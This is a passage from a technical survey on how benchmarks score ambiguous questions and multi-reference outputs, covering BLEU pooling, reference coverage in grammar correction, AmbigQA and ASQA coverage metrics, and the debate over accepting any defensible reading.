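Anything in Orlando is in Florida, but the reverse isn't true, so "Florida" is never another wording of "Orlando". The state is wrong as an answer to which city hosts a match, as "France" was for "Paris", but right as an answer to which state hosts it. A question that only asks "where" doesn't specify the level of detail. Li and colleagues follow the key, so "Europe" is wrong as the location of the Eiffel Tower if the key is "France", and right if the key is "Europe". This makes the marks consistent, but whoever wrote the key has chosen one level of detail for everybody. Kamalloo and colleagues were more lenient about the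 Citrus Bowl, an American football game, and accepted either the name of the stadium or "Orlando, Florida".

The example of the band and its singer is one of the two debatable answers in the alias check. The question was "Who sang the song Tell Me Something Good?", the key was "Rufus and Chaka Khan", and the model answered "Rufus". Chaka Khan was the vocalist of Rufus, so the database treats the shorter name as an alias. Si and colleagues could not agree on whether it would satisfy the person asking. Their disagreement makes sense if the question has two readings. If it asks which act made the record, "Rufus" is a shorter wording of the right answer. If it asks whose voice is on the record, the answer is "Chaka Khan", and "Rufus" is the name of her band.

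A flat list of all three names would accept all of these responses, but it wouldn't record which question each name answers. If the designer later rewrote the item as "Who was the lead singer on Tell Me Something Good?", they would need to remove "Rufus" from the key, but the list wouldn't show that.

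## Several reference texts for translation and other writing

Nobody can list every good translation of a sentence the way an answer key can list every name a stadium has had. Designers of translation tests therefore collect a few references, which are translations written by people, and measure how closely a system's output resembles them. The references are only a small sample of the acceptable-answer set, so a good translation will usually match none of them exactly, and the score has to give partial credit. The score also depends on how the metric combines the references.

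### How BLEU pools its references

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, introduced what became the standard metric for machine translation. It counts n-grams, meaning sequences of n consecutive words, for n from 1 to 4. Klinger, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Framework for Fluency-based Multi-Reference Evaluation in Grammatical Error Correction*, restate its treatment of several references as

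p_n = Σ min(C(g), max_i R_i(g)) / Σ C(g)

where the sums run over the different n-grams g in the candidate translation, C(g) is how often g occurs in the candidate, and R_i(g) is how often it occurs in reference i. An n-gram counts as a match if any reference contains it, but only up to the highest number of times it occurs in a single reference. This cap prevents a system from earning points by repeating common words. If two references each contain "the" once, the candidate "the the the the the the" gets credit for one word out of six.

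The score combines the four precisions:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty, needed because a system can get high precision by writing very little. The metric takes the reference closest in length to the candidate. If the candidate has c words and that reference has r, BP is 1 when c is at least r and e^(1 − r/c) when c is smaller. A seven-word candidate gets no penalty if the references have six and ten words, but with only the ten-word reference, its score would be multiplied by 0.65. Papineni and colleagues add up matches and lengths over the whole test set before dividing, so one sentence without a matching four-word sequence doesn't reduce the overall score to zero.

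The alternative closest to any-match scoring compares the candidate with each whole reference and keeps the best score, as SQuAD's graders do with F1.

### A sentence that fits neither reading

Suppose a system has to reword "He waited by the bank". One annotator writes "he waited by the river bank" and another "he waited by the savings office". The system produces "he waited by the river office", which is wrong under both readings. The output and both reference texts have six words each, so there is no length penalty.

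| | Both references pooled | River reference alone | Savings reference alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 6/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Two-word sequences | 4/5 | 4/5 | 3/5 |
| Three-word sequences | 3/4 | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Four-word sequences | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| BLEU for this sentence | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

With pooling, every word in the candidate matches, because "river" is in one reference and "office" is in the other. Neither reference contains "river office", so some longer sequences don't match, but they lower the score no more than they would with the river reference alone. Scoring the candidate against each reference separately and keeping the best score removes the perfect word match, but the sentence still gets 0.76. Another candidate, "he was waiting beside the river", is right under the first reading but gets 0, because it shares no three-word sequence with either reference.

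Pooling works well when the differences between references are independent. If one reference has "she bought a sofa" and another has "she purchased a couch", then "she bought a couch" is equally good and deserves 4/4, not the 3/4 it would get against either reference alone. Pooling works poorly when one choice depends on another, as when the references follow different readings, because the counts don't show which choices belong together.

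Two references for the same sentence can conflict in this way even when no word is ambiguous. *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification* (Choshen and Abend, 2018) gives the learner's sentence "This is especially to people who are overseas." One annotator corrected it to "especially true for people" and the other to "especially relevant to people". If a system wrote "especially true to people", every word and seven of the eight two-word sequences in its sentence would appear in at least one of the two corrections, but the sentence would be bad English.

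Klinger and colleagues measured how much pooling references can raise scores. They had DeepSeek-V3 correct essays in Czech, Estonian and Ukrainian, and scored the results with GLEU, a metric related to BLEU that also penalizes errors left over from the original text. Their pooling gives more credit than BLEU's because it adds up the counts from all references instead of taking the highest. In all seven collections of essays, the pooled score was 0.001 to 0.044 higher than the best score against a single reference. They did not compare the scores with human ratings, so it is unclear how much of the extra credit went to sensible mixtures of the references.

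### Scores from different numbers of references

Papineni and colleagues warn against comparing scores based on different numbers of references. On a test of about 500 sentences, the same human translator's translations scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two, so the score with four references was 35% higher.

An additional reference can add matches but not remove them, so BLEU's four n-gram precisions rise or stay the same. A system that scores 0.30 against four references may therefore translate worse than one that scores 0.27 against two. The total score can occasionally fall, because BLEU penalizes a candidate that is shorter than the reference closest to it in length. A ten-word candidate has no penalty with an eight-word reference, but adding an eleven-word reference makes that the closest one and introduces a penalty of about 10%.

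No fixed conversion can correct for this, because changing the references affects some systems more than others. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) scored the top seven English–German systems from the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) against two references. With the original reference, Microsoft Research Asia's system came first with 46.0 out of 100 and Facebook's came sixth with 43.6. With a heavily paraphrased version of the same reference, Facebook's came first with 15.1 and Microsoft's got 14.2. Human raters had also put Facebook's system first. Each score used a single reference, so two scores based on the same number of references still aren't comparable if the reference texts differ.

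Metrics that average over references can give a perfect answer a lower score as more references are added. Choshen and Abend found this problem in SARI, a metric for simplified text that blends its references. A system that copied one reference word for word scored lower the more references there were, because its output also had to resemble the others. They proposed a version that compares the output with each reference separately and keeps the highest score.

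### Too few references

Most tests have one or two references per sentence, far fewer than the number of right answers. To study this in grammar correction, Choshen and Abend asked crowdworkers to correct 52 sentences of at most 15 words, making only necessary changes. Based on how often the same corrections recurred, they estimated that a much larger crowd would produce an average of about 1,350 different corrections per sentence. Some of those would be mistakes, but other people who checked the collected corrections judged even the rarest valid 78% of the time. Only about nine corrections per sentence would each come from at least one person in a hundred, and together these make up 58% of what people write.

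Choshen and Abend then calculated the score of an imaginary perfect corrector, one that always makes a valid correction and varies its choices as people do. Even with 20 references per sentence, its output would exactly match one of them only about half the time. The field's usual measure, F0.5, compares individual edits and gives precision more weight than recall. With two references, the perfect corrector's F0.5 is 0.42.

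Two real systems of the time scored higher than that. They had not surpassed human editors. Systems of that period changed much less than people did, and mostly fixed errors with few possible corrections, such as a missing plural. Choshen and Abend explain why a strict key encourages this. A system trained to maximize its score should leave a suspicious phrase alone whenever

p_correct × p_coverage < 1 − p_detect

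where p_correct is the probability that the system finds a valid correction, p_coverage is the probability that the references contain a given valid correction, and p_detect is the probability that the phrase is really wrong. Suppose that a phrase is wrong with probability 0.8 and the system can fix it with probability 0.7. If the references cover a quarter of valid corrections, trying to fix the phrase pays off with probability 0.175 and ignoring it with probability 0.2. If they cover half, fixing it pays off with probability 0.35, and the system should try.

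Dividing every score by the human score doesn't solve the problem, because coverage is high for spelling and plurals but low for word choice, so missing references lower a cautious system's score less than an ambitious one's. Choshen and Abend took a system's 100 best outputs for each sentence and selected the one that scored highest. When there were more references, the selected outputs changed more words.

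References still miss many good corrections by newer models. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) examined 1,730 corrections in which a fine-tuned GPT-4o differed from the reference. A key that contained only the reference would have counted all of them as mismatches. Two language models compared each correction with the reference, and people decided the cases where the models disagreed. GPT-4o's correction was better in 35.61% of cases, the reference was better in 26.24%, and the two were equally valid in 38.15%.

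Some researchers instead score grammar corrections without references. Wu, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation*, train a model on human preferences between corrections and use its predictions as the score. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) also scores a correction using only the original sentence. Fluency is not enough, according to the paper, because a fluent correction may no longer express what the writer meant.

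### Whether more references help

Researchers usually test a translation metric by checking whether it ranks systems or sentences as human raters do. One common measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

Freitag and colleagues tested extra reference translations for 22 English–German systems. They commissioned a second professional translation, then had linguists paraphrase both the existing reference and the new one as much as possible without changing the meaning.

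| References used for BLEU | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Original translation | 0.72 |
| Second translation | 0.76 |
| Both translations, pooled | 0.75 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 0.79 |
| Both paraphrases, pooled | 0.79 |
| All four, pooled | 0.75 |

Two translations together did no better than the second one alone, and a single paraphrase did better than all four texts pooled. The differences are modest, since 0.07 corresponds to about eight of the 231 pairs of systems, but the paraphrases also improved agreement on the previous year's test. Freitag and colleagues attribute the result to translators tending to keep the word order and sentence structure of the original, so that a second translation often contains the same kind of phrasing as the first. The most common four-word match for Facebook's system was the German for "he said" with its punctuation. With paraphrased references,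 the most common matches were phrases such as "Wheeling, West Virginia", which carry more of the meaning.

*Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about extra references. Zouhar and Bojar tested six metrics using four human translations of English news into Czech as references. The metrics included learned ones such as COMET and BLEURT, which are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. Each sentence was scored against each reference separately. With a single reference, agreement with human ratings averaged between 0.129 and 0.154, depending on the translation. Averaging the scores from all four raised it to 0.166, and keeping the best score gave 0.165. Gains became negligible after about seven references.

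The two results are compatible. Zouhar and Bojar ranked translations of individual sentences, where a good translation can easily lose points because the reference translator happened to choose different words. Using several references reduces this effect of chance. Freitag and colleagues ranked whole systems over 1,997 sentences, which already averages out most of it. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the references share, and neither does adding more references of the same kind. In an older study that Zouhar and Bojar cite, 3,000 sentences with one reference each were about as useful for BLEU as 100 to 200 sentences with six or seven.

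More recent papers find that additional references also help somewhat in scoring other kinds of writing. *References Matter* (2025) reports that they bring metrics for summaries closer to human judgements on one of its datasets, SummEval. With one reference, BLEURT usually did worse there than ROUGE, which counts shared words, but with more references it did better than word-counting metrics. The metrics still agreed only weakly with human judgements of individual summaries. *BLEUBERI* (2025) finds that BLEU agrees better with people's preferences between chatbot responses when it has more references, even though language models wrote those references.

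For model judges, the first reference helps much more than later ones. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models choose the better of two responses and checked their choices against human verdicts. A reference answer written by GPT-4o raised average accuracy over five datasets from 73.7% to 79.1%. Taking each judge's majority verdict over several runs, each with a different model's reference, raised accuracy only from 78.2% to 78.9% on four of the datasets. Putting three references into one prompt was worse than using a single reference. Judges scored 76.2% when told to consider the overall similarity to all three, and 74.8% when told to look for the best match to any one of them. The second instruction is close to any-match scoring, which is easy to compute but can be hard for a model to follow.

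### When the references are wrong

Extra references are useful only if they are good, and human translations are no longer reliably better than the output of the systems they help to score. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined WMT tests in which professional annotators had marked errors in both the human references and the systems' output. The reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Over the three years, annotators found errors in 19% to 87% of a reference's segments, depending on the language pair.

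Kim and colleagues also put deliberate errors into references, such as changing a painter's name from Vicente Siso to Pablo Picasso. Even the two most robust metrics in the study, both learned, scored a translation higher with the wrong name in the reference than with the right one in 23% and 27% of cases.

Machine translations can serve as references where people have not written any. WMT's 2026 test had ten language pairs without human references. For each document, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, produced up to 26 machine translations and used learned metrics that need no reference to choose one as the reference. In the first selection, about 150 of the 3,277 documents were in the wrong language, such as Russian instead of Kazakh. Preferring the candidate most similar to other leading candidates still left 87 flagged documents, because several candidates could make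 the same mistake. A penalty based on automatic language detection removed them all. Human raters later scored the chosen translations level with the strongest systems when a frontier model had produced them, and up to 17 points lower when it had not.

Scoring a translation against each reference and keeping the best score can give full marks to a translation that repeats one reference's mistake, as with SQuAD's keys. Averaging the scores over seven references reduces the faulty reference's influence to one seventh. In Zouhar and Bojar's test, the average agreed with human ratings as well as the best score did.

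For an ambiguous item, averaging scores across references penalizes a correct answer for not matching the other reading. The correct answer "he waited by the river bank" matches all six words of one reference and four of six in the other, for an average of 5/6. The meaningless "he waited by the river office" matches five of six in each, so it also averages 5/6.

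## Listing every reading of a question

Pooling or averaging the answers in a key removes the link between each answer and its reading. Min and colleagues keep that link in AmbigQA by storing each answer with a rewritten question that has only that answer. For the film question, 4 November 2001 is paired with a version ending "at the Odeon Leicester Square", and 16 November with one ending "in cinemas". A model being tested has to produce every answer and, in the full task, the rewritten questions too.

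### How annotators built the lists

The dataset covers 14,042 search queries from Natural Questions. Crowdworkers wrote the lists in a stage called generation. Each worker searched English Wikipedia for every plausible answer to a question. If there were several, the worker made a minimal edit to the question for each one, so that each new version had only that answer. Workers also recorded different wordings of the same answer, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan", so the answer key separates these from answers to different readings. For questions whose answer changes over time, they wrote versions for up to three of the most recent events before 2018.

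Workers then validated the development and test questions. Two workers had independently listed answers to each question, and the 37% of questions where their answers matched exactly were accepted without further review. For the rest, a third worker, who could see the pages the first two had opened, either marked each list as correct or incorrect or combined the valid entries into a new list. Each training question had only one worker and was not validated.

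The share of questions with more than one answer was 51% in the development set, 56% in the test set and 47% in the training set. The training figure is lower presumably because a single worker missed some. Min and colleagues sorted 100 development questions by the source of their ambiguity.

| What is ambiguous | Share | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event | 39% | In which season of *Grey's Anatomy* do Meredith and Derek marry? | Season 5 (informally), season 7 (legally) |
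| A property | 27% | How many episodes does season 2 of *Seven Deadly Sins* have? | 25 without a separately released special, 26 with it |
| The person or thing | 23% | How many sacks does the American footballer Clay Matthews have? | 69.5 (Clay Matthews Jr.), 91.5 (Clay Matthews III) |
| The type of answer | 16% | Who sings "What a Beautiful Name"? | Hillsong Live (the group), Brooke Ligertwood (its lead singer) |
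| The time | 13% | When does the new *Family Guy* season come out? | One date each for seasons 14, 15 and 16 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some questions are ambiguous in several ways. Another 3% ask two things at once, such as who was British prime minister and who was viceroy during the Quit India movement.

### Scoring a list of answers

Suppose that a response contains m answers, y₁ to y_m, each with a rewritten question x_i. The key has n readings, and reading j has a rewritten question q_j and a set W_j of accepted wordings of its answer. Each answer in the response gets a correctness score,

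c_i = max_j 1[y_i ∈ W_j] × f(x_i, q_j)

where f measures how similar the two rewritten questions are, from 0 to 1. Then

precision = Σ c_i / m, recall = Σ c_i / n

and F1 combines the two as it does for SQuAD, except that it now counts whole answers instead of words. To score the answers alone, the grader sets f to 1.

One item asks where *Snow White and the Huntsman* was filmed. Its answer key has three readings: the United Kingdom for principal photography, Marloes Sands Beach for the beach scenes and Gateholm island for the castle. The table compares coverage scoring with any-match scoring, under the rule that a response fails if any of its answers is wrong.

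| Response | Any-match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| United Kingdom and Marloes Sands Beach | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.8 |
| All three places | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three and three wrong places | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 |

The last response is half wrong, yet it gets a higher F1 than the first, which contains no mistakes. A response that gives only one right answer to an item with n readings gets an F1 of 2/(n + 1). When Min and colleagues' model was asked who played Kelly on *The Drew Carey Show*, it correctly named one of four actresses and got 0.40. A respondent who always gave exactly one right answer could score at most about 0.74 on the whole test, given how many answers its questions have.

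Two stricter variants also score the rewritten questions. The first uses BLEU as f, which works badly because the rewritten questions differ from the original by only a few words. With the right answers supplied, copying the original question each time scored 47.4 out of 100, more than the trained models that Min and colleagues compared it with. The second variant, EDIT-F1, compares only the words that the respondent added or deleted. For "Who made the play the crucible?", the rewrite in the key changes "made" to "wrote". A respondent who only adds "in 2012" gets 0 because no edits match. Copying the original also gets 0, but so can a good rewrite that uses different words from the key.

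### Finding readings and recognising them

Min and colleagues also used F1 to measure agreement between people. Two generators' answer lists for the same question had an F1 of 60.8 out of 100. When two of the paper's authors validated a sample of 50 questions themselves, their F1 against the workers was 89.0.

The generators had to find the readings themselves, while the validators mostly judged lists that other people had written. The gap between the two figures suggests that people overlook many readings they accept once somebody points them out. The validators' decisions fit this explanation, since for 39% of questions they accepted both lists even though the lists differed.

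High agreement among validators doesn't show that the lists are complete, because a reading that neither generator found will probably be missing from the final key. Suppose each generator finds any reading with probability 0.6, independently of the other, and lists nothing wrong. Their lists will agree at an F1 of about 0.6, and both will miss 0.4² = 16% of the readings. If some readings are harder to spot than others, the same level of agreement implies that both miss more than 16%. But some of the real disagreement came from wrong answers, which would make the estimate of missed readings too high.

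The original Natural Questions answers provide a partial check on whether the lists are complete. They were missing from 29.4% of the development lists, but the original answer was reasonable in only 4% of a sample of 50 such cases. That is about 1% of all development questions. But an annotator who gives a single answer will usually choose an obvious reading, so this check is of little use for rarer ones.

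### One paragraph for all the readings

A list of answers may not help someone who doesn't know why the question has more than one. *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of who ruled France in 1830. A list would name two kings without mentioning that a revolution had replaced one with the other. *ASQA* therefore asks for a single paragraph that gives every answer and explains how the answers are related. Annotators who could see AmbigQA's readings wrote such paragraphs for 6,316 of its questions, averaging 65 words each. *ASQA* excludes questions with more than six readings because they would be hard to cover in a coherent paragraph.

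ASQA measures coverage in two ways. STR-EM is the share of the key's short answers that appear word for word in the paragraph. For Disambig-F1, a reading-comprehension model tries to answer each rewritten question using only the paragraph, and the grader compares its answers with the key. Disambig-F1 is closer to what a reader needs, because a paragraph can name two kings without making clear who ruled when.

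Both measures reflect only recall, so long responses have an advantage. A system that returned one Wikipedia passage of about 197 words scored 45.0 on STR-EM, while a model that wrote 63-word answers from such passages scored 33.6. Human judges had a similar overall impression of the two. The final score is therefore

DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L)

where ROUGE-L compares the response's wording with the annotators' paragraphs and lowers the score of a padded response.

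ASQA also supports the idea that finding readings is the hard part. People who wrote paragraphs with the list of readings in front of them scored 98.4 on STR-EM. Others, who were given only the question and had to find the readings themselves, scored 51.8 on a set of 200 questions. Human judges who checked 45 questions found that the two groups had covered 94.3% and 52.7% of the readings, so differences in wording don't explain the gap. However, the second group had no special training for the task, and the first could copy answers from the list.

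A response can name every acceptable answer and still mix up the readings. One question in *AmbigDocs*, by Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), asks in which state Judge Day was born, and the accompanying documents describe three judges with that name. The response "Judge Day was born in Alabama, Rhode Island, and Ohio" would get full marks on STR-EM because it contains every state in the key, but it treats the three judges as one person. A complete response matches every judge with the right state. Lee and colleagues call the Judge Day response a merged answer and consider this the worst kind of incomplete response. Incomplete responses can also be partial (only some of the judges, each with the right state), ambiguous (one state, without saying which judge) or empty.

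### How complete recent models' answers are

*DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests models on much longer lists. It has 3,600 questions generated from Wikidata, a database of facts, and half of them contain a name that several things share. One question asks which films were directed by cast members of *City of God*, a title shared by films from 2002 and 2011. A program finds the answers by following the same steps for each film, so the answer key doesn't depend on an annotator remembering the second film. The average ambiguous question has 3.3 readings and 10.3 answers.

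The best model in the study was GPT-5, which could search a local copy of Wikipedia.

| GPT-5 | Precision | Recall | Exact match with the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions without a shared name | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Questions with a shared name | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.13 |

Most of the answers GPT-5 listed were correct, but on ambiguous questions it found fewer than half of the acceptable answers, partly because of the search tool. Ji and colleagues attribute 71% of GPT-5's failures to incomplete retrieval. Recall on ambiguous questions rose by 0.13 when they prompted the model to clarify and expand the question before answering.

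Exact match is also very sensitive to errors in the key. People who checked 90 of the questions without a shared name judged 91.6% of the answers correct. These questions have 8.8 answers on average, and if errors were independent, only about 46% of lists that long would be entirely correct. Errors probably cluster, so the real share may be higher, but even a perfect respondent would score well below 1.

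Newer models still missed readings they could answer. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to list all plausible answers to each of 1,000 ambiguous AmbigQA questions. Its average F1 was 46.9 out of 100, and it gave exactly the right set for 16.8% of questions. The answer key included only answers that GPT-5.5 had given in at least nine of ten attempts at the rewritten question, so missing knowledge can't explain the answers it left out.

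Errors in AmbigQA explain some of the low score. Tang and colleagues put together 100 questions with carefully checked answer lists, taking 96 of the questions from AmbigQA. On this set, GPT-5.5 reached an F1 of 68.5 and got 35% of the answer lists exactly right. The improvement comes partly from better answer lists and partly from the researchers' choice of which questions to include.

One question they excluded asks who has the most likes on Instagram. AmbigQA's key has separate versions for 2015, 2016 and 2017, but the question has only one answer on the day somebody asks it. AmbigQA's instructions encouraged workers to write such lists, so the questions it counts as ambiguous, over half the total, include some that had only one reading when they were asked. Another question, about who made the song "Total Eclipse of the Heart", had six rewritten versions but only two answers: Jim Steinman,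 who wrote it, and Bonnie Tyler, who recorded it. If a grader sets n to the number of rewritten versions, someone who names both people gets a recall of only one third.

In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) tested more directly whether models leave out readings they can handle. They used 204 database requests, such as "the average rental price per day" of a group of films. A model can average each film's daily price, or divide the average price by the average rental period. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, the first method gives $2.00 and the second gives $1.50.

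Xu and colleagues also wrote two specific versions of each request, one per reading, and told the models to include queries for other supported interpretations. Models often gave only one reading of the open request even when they got both specific versions right. In those cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave both readings 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%. When a request specified one reading, the models almost never treated the choice as open.

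Dividing the task into steps helps. Xu and colleagues had a model first decide which readings a request allowed, then answer each one separately. The share of ambiguous requests for which the model answered every reading was 29 to 63 percentage points higher than when it gave a single answer. In Tang and colleagues' test, writing clarified questions before answering them raised GPT-5.5's F1 on the 100 checked questions from 68.5 to 77.9, although the researchers had tuned the method's cut-off to maximize F1.

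### When coverage scoring is fair

Coverage scoring is fair if the instructions ask for every answer. Most people who ask a question expect one answer, and that is what models usually give. In Su and Cardie (2026), *Knowing but Not Showing*, models nearly always answered AmbigQA's questions directly, even though, when asked, they could often tell that a question was ambiguous. Scoring those responses for coverage would penalize the models for not following an instruction they weren't given, so any-match scoring is the better choice there.

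F1 also treats all readings as equally important. If a question has two readings, a response that correctly answers only one gets 0.67, whichever one it is. Min and colleagues examined 15 responses in which their model gave only one of several right answers, and in four of them it had arguably chosen the most likely one. For instance, someone who asks who "did" a song more likely means its famous performer than its little-known writer. Lee and colleagues point out that when several people share a name but one is much more likely to be meant, an answer about that person alone can be more useful than no answer.

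Some ambiguous questions have a list as the answer under each reading. The question about *City of God* asks for "films", so an answer about the 2002 cast should include all of that cast's films, but the question doesn't ask the respondent to cover both casts. A grader could compute F1 against each reading's list separately and keep the highest score. In Ji and colleagues' key, the 2002 cast directed two films and the 2011 cast directed four. Someone who names only the 2002 cast's two films would get 1 under this rule, compared with 0.5 against the combined list.

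If the instructions do ask for all readings, the test should include clear questions too, so that a respondent can't do well by always adding alternatives. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, train a small model this way, rewarding recall on ambiguous questions and precision on clear ones. After training on database requests, the model found every reading of 74.1% of the ambiguous ones, and its precision on clear ones was 74.7%, up from 18.8% with prompting alone. It did less well on questions about a passage in a conversation, where precision on the clear ones stayed at about 41%, so more than half of the answers it listed were not in the key. Saparina and Lapata argue that where safety is at stake, extra interpretations are better than silently choosing the wrong one.

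An average F1 doesn't distinguish between missing and extra answers. A response gets 0.5 if it gives one right answer to a question with three readings, and also if it gives the right answer plus two wrong ones to a question with a single reading. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, therefore reports F1 together with the share of responses that match the whole list, the share that contain the correct answer along with extra ones, and the share with no right answers.

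## The case for accepting any defensible answer

Someone who asks a question usually wants one answer, so a respondent who sees several readings has to choose. Guerdan and colleagues argue that any defensible choice deserves full credit. In their example, the respondent must decide whether the statement "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory toward a person or group. An American may know "Cheesehead" as a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, and answer no. A Dutch person may think of a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. The instructions don't specify whose usage counts, so the valid response set is {yes, no}.

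Benchmark designers usually combine several people's ratings of an item into a single answer, K. The usual score is then P(Y = K), the probability that the response Y matches K. Guerdan and colleagues define true performance as P(Y ∈ V), the probability that the response is in the set of valid responses, V. In a synthetic experiment with randomly generated data, they found that the usual score was lower than true performance, and that the gap grew with the share of ambiguous items.

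Suppose a share q of the items have two right answers, and a model gives one of the two 90% of the time, but only half of those answers match the key. Scoring against the key then lowers the model's score by q × 0.9 × 0.5, or 4.5 points if 10% of the items are ambiguous and 18 points if 40% are. Because the data were synthetic, the experiment can't show how large the shortfall is on real tests.

Xu and colleagues tested four models on 79 questions from BIRD, a benchmark of database questions. They chose only questions with two valid interpretations that give different results. The models averaged 25% when scored against BIRD's own answer key and 57% when either interpretation counted. The 57% figure depends on generous judgements about which interpretations are valid. One question asks how many patients with a normal level of a certain liver enzyme are male. BIRD's answer is 1,924, the number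 of laboratory records, while all four models counted patients and answered 45. A count of records is hard to defend as an answer to that question, so replacing 1,924 with 45 may be better than accepting both.

### The argument in steps

The case for any-match scoring can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The item has several defensible readings, each with its own right answer.
2. Nothing in the question, the instructions or the context selects one of them.
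3. A right answer under any of these readings shows the skill that the test measures.
4. So a right answer under any of them should earn full credit.

The conclusion also depends on what the score is for. An evaluator measuring what a model can do has reason to accept it, but someone who wants to predict how often users will get the answer they had in mind could agree with all three premises and still prefer another score.

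### Common and rare readings

A correct answer to a rare reading is of little use to a person who meant the common one. Wang, Kwok and colleagues therefore reject any-match scoring for financial questions in *FinInteract* (2026). One question asks for the operating income of Meta Platforms, which in 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps segment. For each question, they designate one reading as intended without telling the model which, and they mark the answer to the other reading wrong.

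They also compared the two kinds of marking on 200 AmbigQA questions.

| Model | Right on any accepted reading | Right on the target reading | Right on the target reading after learning which it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 72.5% | 31.5% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 39.0% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.0% | 36.0% | 62.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that accepting any reading overstates competence by a factor of 2.1 to 2.3, but the models in the middle column had no way of knowing which reading was the target. A respondent who knew every answer and chose between two readings at random would score 50%, losing the other half to bad luck.

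The last column is a fairer comparison, and it still supports part of their objection. Even when GPT-4o was given the reading to answer, it scored 15.5 points lower than under any-match scoring. Any-match scoring lets respondents answer whichever reading they know about, so a point shows only that they could answer at least one reading, not that they could answer a typical one.

Wang and colleagues also measured which reading people take. Five annotators saw each financial question with the relevant passage and wrote the answer they would put in an answer key. They were unanimous on 93% of the questions, which suggests that one reading was usually much more obvious than the other, but they chose the intended reading only 34% of the time. Someone who read the questions as the annotators did and made no mistakes would therefore score about 34% on this benchmark.

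A grader could instead credit each answer in proportion to how likely its reading of the question is. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026), a paper on estimating uncertainty in language models, has a model assign each reading a probability of being the right one. If the common reading has probability 0.9, its answer would earn 0.9 and the answer to the rare reading 0.1. The average score would estimate how often users get what they meant, which is useful to somebody choosing a product. But it would be a poor measure of skill, because an analyst who correctly works out the figure for the less common reading has done equally good work.

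### When context selects a reading

Many words are ambiguous only in isolation. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested six models on 49 names that can refer to a company or to something else, such as Apple and Amazon. A request for Apple's founding year can only be about the company. When such a property was the only clue, the models chose the right reading 80.0% of the time. Accuracy was higher when the clue pointed to the reading they usually favoured (85.4%) than when it pointed to the other (74.5%). In one error, a model asked for the gender of "Amazon" took the name to mean the company and replied that a company doesn't have a gender.

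That reply is true of the company, but it shouldn't earn credit, because the question makes sense only for the Amazons of Greek myth. If it did earn credit, the mistake would be in the acceptable-answer set, not in any-match scoring. A reading that context rules out isn't defensible, so its answer doesn't belong in the set. This may apply to the Meta question, which asks about the company and not about one of its segments. People can still disagree about how much context is enough to rule out a reading.

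In other cases the designer has a reading in mind but gives the respondent no sign of it. If several rows of a database tie for the highest value, a question about "the highest" could call for one of them or all of them. Xu and colleagues found that BIRD's own answers return a single row over 90% of the time, as do those written for Spider, a similar benchmark. Spider also includes questions from two older datasets, whose answers return a single row in only 21 of 247 cases. A model could learn from the training examples which convention each set of questions follows, but a higher score would then reflect familiarity with the benchmark.

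### Right by accident

A respondent can take one reading, make a mistake, and arrive at the answer to another, as with the misremembered date in the film question. If e is the probability of a mistake under the respondent's own reading, and h is the probability that the mistaken answer is another member of the set, the respondent gets false credit with probability e × h. Suppose someone is wrong about the film's date 20% of the time, and their wrong guesses are spread evenly over 50 dates, one of which is in the set. They get false credit 0.4% of the time.

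On a yes/no item with both answers in the set, h is 1. An American who knows that "Cheesehead" is affectionate but carelessly answers yes still gets the point, as does everyone else who answers. This item, which is Guerdan and colleagues' own example, therefore raises every score and doesn't separate good respondents from bad ones. Such an item needs a further question, such as which usage the respondent had in mind, or it should be left out of the average.

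Items with a short list of plausible answers have a milder form of the same problem. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a puzzle in which a model must infer a rule from examples and use it to produce a coloured grid. The examples suggest that the result is a line either at the top or on the right. A model that notices this but not the principle that decides between the two positions still gets the right grid about half the time.

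A designer can check whether an answer was accidental by asking about the same thing again. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, argue that a reasonable answer doesn't by itself show that a model understood the request, since familiar wording may have been enough to produce it. They look for answers that stay the same when the wording changes and differ when the meaning does. A designer could also ask a specific version of the question for each reading, as Xu and colleagues did with their database requests. Models answered those versions correctly in 80–98% of cases. Accidental matches are probably rare in that kind of test, because the result is calculated over a whole database and a random error seldom produces the other valid result.

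### Switching between readings

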